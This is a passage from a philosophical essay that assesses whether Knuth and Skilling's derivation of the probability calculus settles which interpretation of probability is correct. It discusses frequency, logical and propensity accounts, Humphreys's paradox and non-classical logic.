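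Knuth and Skilling also say that their formula, which makes a probability a ratio of measures, is "essentially" the old definition of probability as the number of successes divided by the number of trials. They call that definition discredited, because it fails for cases that nobody can repeat, but say they have recovered it "at an abstract level". For example, someone stole the tarts only once, so there are no trials to count, but we can still divide Alice's 2 by the total of 9.

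Knuth and Skilling recover only the division in von Mises's definition. For von Mises, the point of the definition was that the numbers came from counting, so checking the records could show that a probability was wrong. Alice's 2 and the total of 9 are not counts of anything, and Knuth and Skilling let whoever uses the formula choose them. They avoid the difficulty with single cases because they no longer specify what the numbers measure.

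### The case for implication

Knuth has a better argument for degrees of implication than the one about approximate models. Only statements can imply one another. Knuth and Skilling start from a function that is 1 when one statement implies another and 0 when it does not. The function is 0 from "someone stole the tarts" to "Alice stole the tarts", although the theft is some evidence against Alice. They replace this 0 with the degree to which the first statement implies the second, which is 2/6 with the weights used so far.

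On this reading, the purpose of chaining is clear, because the context is what someone takes as known and each link measures how far one piece of knowledge supports a more specific conclusion. In a pudding, two pieces that together weigh 600 grams contain the 200-gram piece, but they don't support it or give a reason for it. One could therefore say that the calculus is meant for statements and that areas and weights merely happen to obey it.

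This explains why people who reason under uncertainty need numbers that depend on a context. But the proof uses only the fact that one element lies inside another, not that the context is known. The 200-gram piece lies inside the 600 grams just as Alice's guilt lies inside "someone did it", and Knuth and Skilling stress that sets and statements have the same structure. The logical reading may describe the most important use of the theorem, but it is not part of what they prove.

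The logical reading also requires a correct degree of implication between statements, which the derivation doesn't supply. Keynes held that once we fix the facts that determine our knowledge, what is probable "has been fixed objectively, and is independent of our opinion". If so, there must be a correct degree to which "Alice, the Knave or no one" implies "Alice". But the derivation allows 2/9, 1/3 and every other number between 0 and 1. Two people who agree on what both statements mean can use ordinary logic to work out whether one implies the other, but they would still have no way to calculate the degree.

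Van Horn's later theorem and *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* are attempts to fill this gap by counting possibilities, and they support the logical reading much better than the symmetries of combination do. But the answer then depends on how one lists the possibilities, as with Van Horn's probabilities for rain. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* accepts that tomorrow's sunrise has a probability of 1/2 for someone who distinguishes only two possibilities, that the sun will rise and that it won't, and attributes any fault to that choice of possibilities.

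### A tendency that would have to run backwards

The calculus might rule out an account of probability even if it cannot pick out a single one. The propensity account is the obvious candidate because of an argument that the philosopher Paul Humphreys published in 1985.

Physical tendencies run from causes to effects. Alice's greed may give her a tendency to leave crumbs. But Bayes' theorem turns a probability of crumbs given Alice's guilt into a probability of her guilt given crumbs, and crumbs in a corridor have no tendency to cause her to steal something an hour earlier.

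Humphreys's own example, with numbers added here, shows that this oddity leads to a contradiction. A lamp emits a photon, a particle of light, towards a half-silvered mirror. The photon has a 0.5 chance of reaching the mirror and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of passing through. A photon that misses the mirror cannot pass through it. So of every 100 photons, we can expect 50 to miss, 30 to reach the mirror without passing through, and 20 to pass through.

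| What happens later | Probability that the photon reached the mirror, by Bayes' theorem | Its tendency to reach the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| It passes through | 20/20 = 1 | 0.5 |
| It does not pass through | 30/80 = 0.375 | 0.5 |

The last column is the same in both rows because nothing that happens at the mirror can change the tendency the photon had when it left the lamp. But if we put 0.5 into the product rule as the probability of reaching the mirror given passing through, the chance that a photon does both is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Calculating it in the other direction gives 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The two results differ, so tendencies like these break the product rule.

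Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Schwarz distinguishes several uses of the condition in a probability. It can, for example, be another event, which makes the conditional probability a ratio, or the set-up that produces the outcome, as in "the probability of heads on a toss". Suárez, in *The Chances of Propensities*, similarly recommends labelling each probability function with its set-up. The lamp then has one function, which gives 0.5 to reaching the mirror and 0.2 to passing through. A photon already at the mirror is a different set-up, and its function gives 0.4 to passing through. Both functions obey all the rules. Within the lamp's function, the probability of having reached the mirror given passing through is still 1, but this is only the ratio 0.2/0.2 and need not correspond to any tendency.

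This solution removes the contradiction, but it makes the link between the two set-ups a matter of physics. The lamp's function implies that 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of the photons that reach the mirror pass through. A photon already at the mirror has the same tendency to pass through, but this is a fact about photons and mirrors that the product rule does not guarantee.

Lyon's *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi* considers a different solution, using axioms that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi published in 1955. Rényi took conditional probability as basic and allowed only some events as conditions. If there are no backward tendencies, we can leave "the photon passes through" off the list of conditions for earlier events. Lyon agrees that this solves Humphreys's paradox, but argues that the paradox is a special case of a more general problem, which remains.

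Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, reviews the replies and notes that critics have been answering at least three different versions of the paradox. He concludes that none of the replies removes its main consequence, that single-case conditional propensities cannot be standard probabilities. The solution with labelled functions is compatible with this, because it stops treating the ratios as propensities. *Propensities and pragmatism* goes further by rejecting what it calls the identity thesis, that propensities are probabilities, and returns to the philosopher Charles Peirce's view of propensities as dispositions.

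The paradox also shows that a supporter of propensities has to reject Knuth and Skilling's premise that any statement except the absurdity can serve as a context for any other. Their chain rule causes no trouble by itself. Passing through implies reaching the mirror, which implies leaving the lamp, and the rule multiplies 0.4 by 0.5 in the order in which the events happen. The premise about contexts is harmless for logical support, because "the photon passed through" implies "the photon reached the mirror", which gives a value of 1. It is also harmless for frequencies, since all 20 of the photons that passed through had reached the mirror. But if probabilities are tendencies, the premise requires a number for the tendency of a photon that has passed through to have reached the mirror earlier, and there is no such tendency to measure.

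So the calculus excludes the view that every conditional probability is a physical tendency, but it allows the view that some probabilities describe tendencies and the others follow from them by arithmetic.

### Which logic probability extends

The philosopher Mark Colyvan raised a different objection to reading probability as extended logic in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*. Cox's theorem assumes classical logic, so it cannot show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty about subjects where classical logic itself is in doubt. The blog post *Limits of Bayesianism* (2011) identifies the most important assumption as the law of excluded middle, which says that "A or not A" is always true.

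Vague words are a common reason to doubt this law. Suppose a tray holds ten tarts. The jam is clearly red in five, clearly not red in three, and somewhere between red and purple in two. Some philosophers would say that the jam in those two is neither red nor not red. On that view, if someone picks a tart at random, the probability that its jam is red is 0.5, the probability that it is not red is 0.3, and the probability that it is red or not red is only 0.8.

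These numbers violate Cox's rule for "not". Cox assumed that the plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its denial. If five of the tarts are on the left side of the tray, "the tart came from the left" also has probability 0.5, but its denial has probability 0.5, not 0.3, so no single rule can give the denial's probability from the statement's.

A defender of classical logic can divide the tray into three groups, "clearly red", "clearly not red" and "borderline", whose probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1. That works for this tray, but it assumes a sharp boundary between clear and borderline cases, and people who doubt the law of excluded middle for "red" will usually doubt it for "borderline" too.

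Knuth and Skilling are less open to this objection than Cox, because they do not use "not". They also say that their results cover all distributive lattices, which include structures where some statements have no classical denial. In the example, their rule for joining exclusive statements still works, since 0.5 and 0.3 make 0.8. But they derive their rule for overlapping statements by cutting the two statements into separate parts, and without classical logic those parts may not be statements. Suppose x and y overlap in v, and there is no statement "x without v" or "y without v". Then there are no separate parts to join, and the premises allow v to have the value 1, x and y the value 2 each, and "x or y" the value 10. The usual rule would require "x or y" to have the value 3.

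Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, shows what a more general theory could look like. He adapts Kolmogorov's axioms so that each logic has its own class of probability functions, with classical logic giving the ordinary ones. Rational degrees of belief then follow a probability function for whichever logic is correct. *Limits of Bayesianism* notes that Kolmogorov also helped to formulate intuitionistic logic, the best-known logic without excluded middle.

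Colyvan's objection is sound, but it matters only for some subjects. Nobody doubts that a die either shows 6 or does not, so the objection does not weaken Cox's theorem for dice, card games or stolen tarts. But the theorem cannot persuade someone who rejects classical logic for vague or unprovable statements, because it assumes that logic.

### The coin in the pudding

Skilling and Knuth think that most of this debate is beside the point. Their example is a plum pudding in which the cook has hidden a sixpenny coin. A slice is a physical part of the pudding, while the probability that the coin is in that slice is somebody's expectation. They say that philosophers distinguish the two, but that both obey the same rules, so "for quantitation at least" it is "a distinction without a difference". They add that a bit of information has no label showing whether a conscious person or a mechanical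 switch produced it.

They are right that proportions and probabilities are calculated in the same way. If each slice is 1/12 of the pudding, two slices are 1/6 of it, and if the coin has a 1/12 probability of being in each slice, it has a 1/6 probability of being in one or the other. Someone could read the answer off a pie chart with 30° sectors without knowing which question the chart represented.

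But they also say that the physical and mental cases share "the same assignments", which is false. Suppose the cook admits that he aimed for the middle of a particular slice, and that he succeeds about half the time. The slice is still 1/12 of the pudding, but the probability that it contains the coin is now about 1/2. If someone then bites on the coin in another slice, the probability falls to 0, but the first slice is still 1/12 of the pudding. The proportion and the probability match only as long as every part of the pudding is equally likely to hold the coin.

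Skilling and Knuth could reply that they call probabilities proportions of "provisional truth", not of pudding, and that one should redraw the chart with a 180° sector when the cook speaks up. This reply is consistent, but the chart then depicts a probability that came from somewhere else and doesn't help anyone decide whether 180° is the right angle.

The answer to that question depends on the account of probability. Suppose early evidence about radium had supported a yearly decay probability of 0.001, and a chemist had adopted that figure. On the propensity account, the chemist was wrong because the atoms' tendency to decay was actually 0.0004 a year. On the frequency account, the chemist was also wrong, because the fraction of atoms that decay each year is not 0.001. On the logical account, 0.001 could have been right given the evidence at the time. On the personal account, the chemist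 made no mistake as long as the figure fitted the chemist's other opinions. On all four accounts, a yearly probability of 0.001 implies a probability of 0.001999 over two years.

In his 2016 talk, Knuth said that a proposed law of nature can be right or wrong, whereas a consistent way of assigning numbers can only be useful or not useful. This is reasonable for the rules, since we could replace them with equivalent rules on another scale. It is much less plausible for the individual numbers, because someone who uses the standard rules and gives radium a yearly decay probability of 0.9 is wrong about radium.

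Skilling and Knuth regard the choice between interpretations of quantum theory as a matter of "free personal preference", because all of them make the same predictions. But the choice between accounts of probability can affect which numbers people use. Someone who wants the chance of rain tomorrow might count how often it rained on similar days, model the physical state of the atmosphere, or ask an experienced forecaster how confident they feel. These methods can give 20%, 30% and 40% for the same day, and each is consistent with the sum and product rules.
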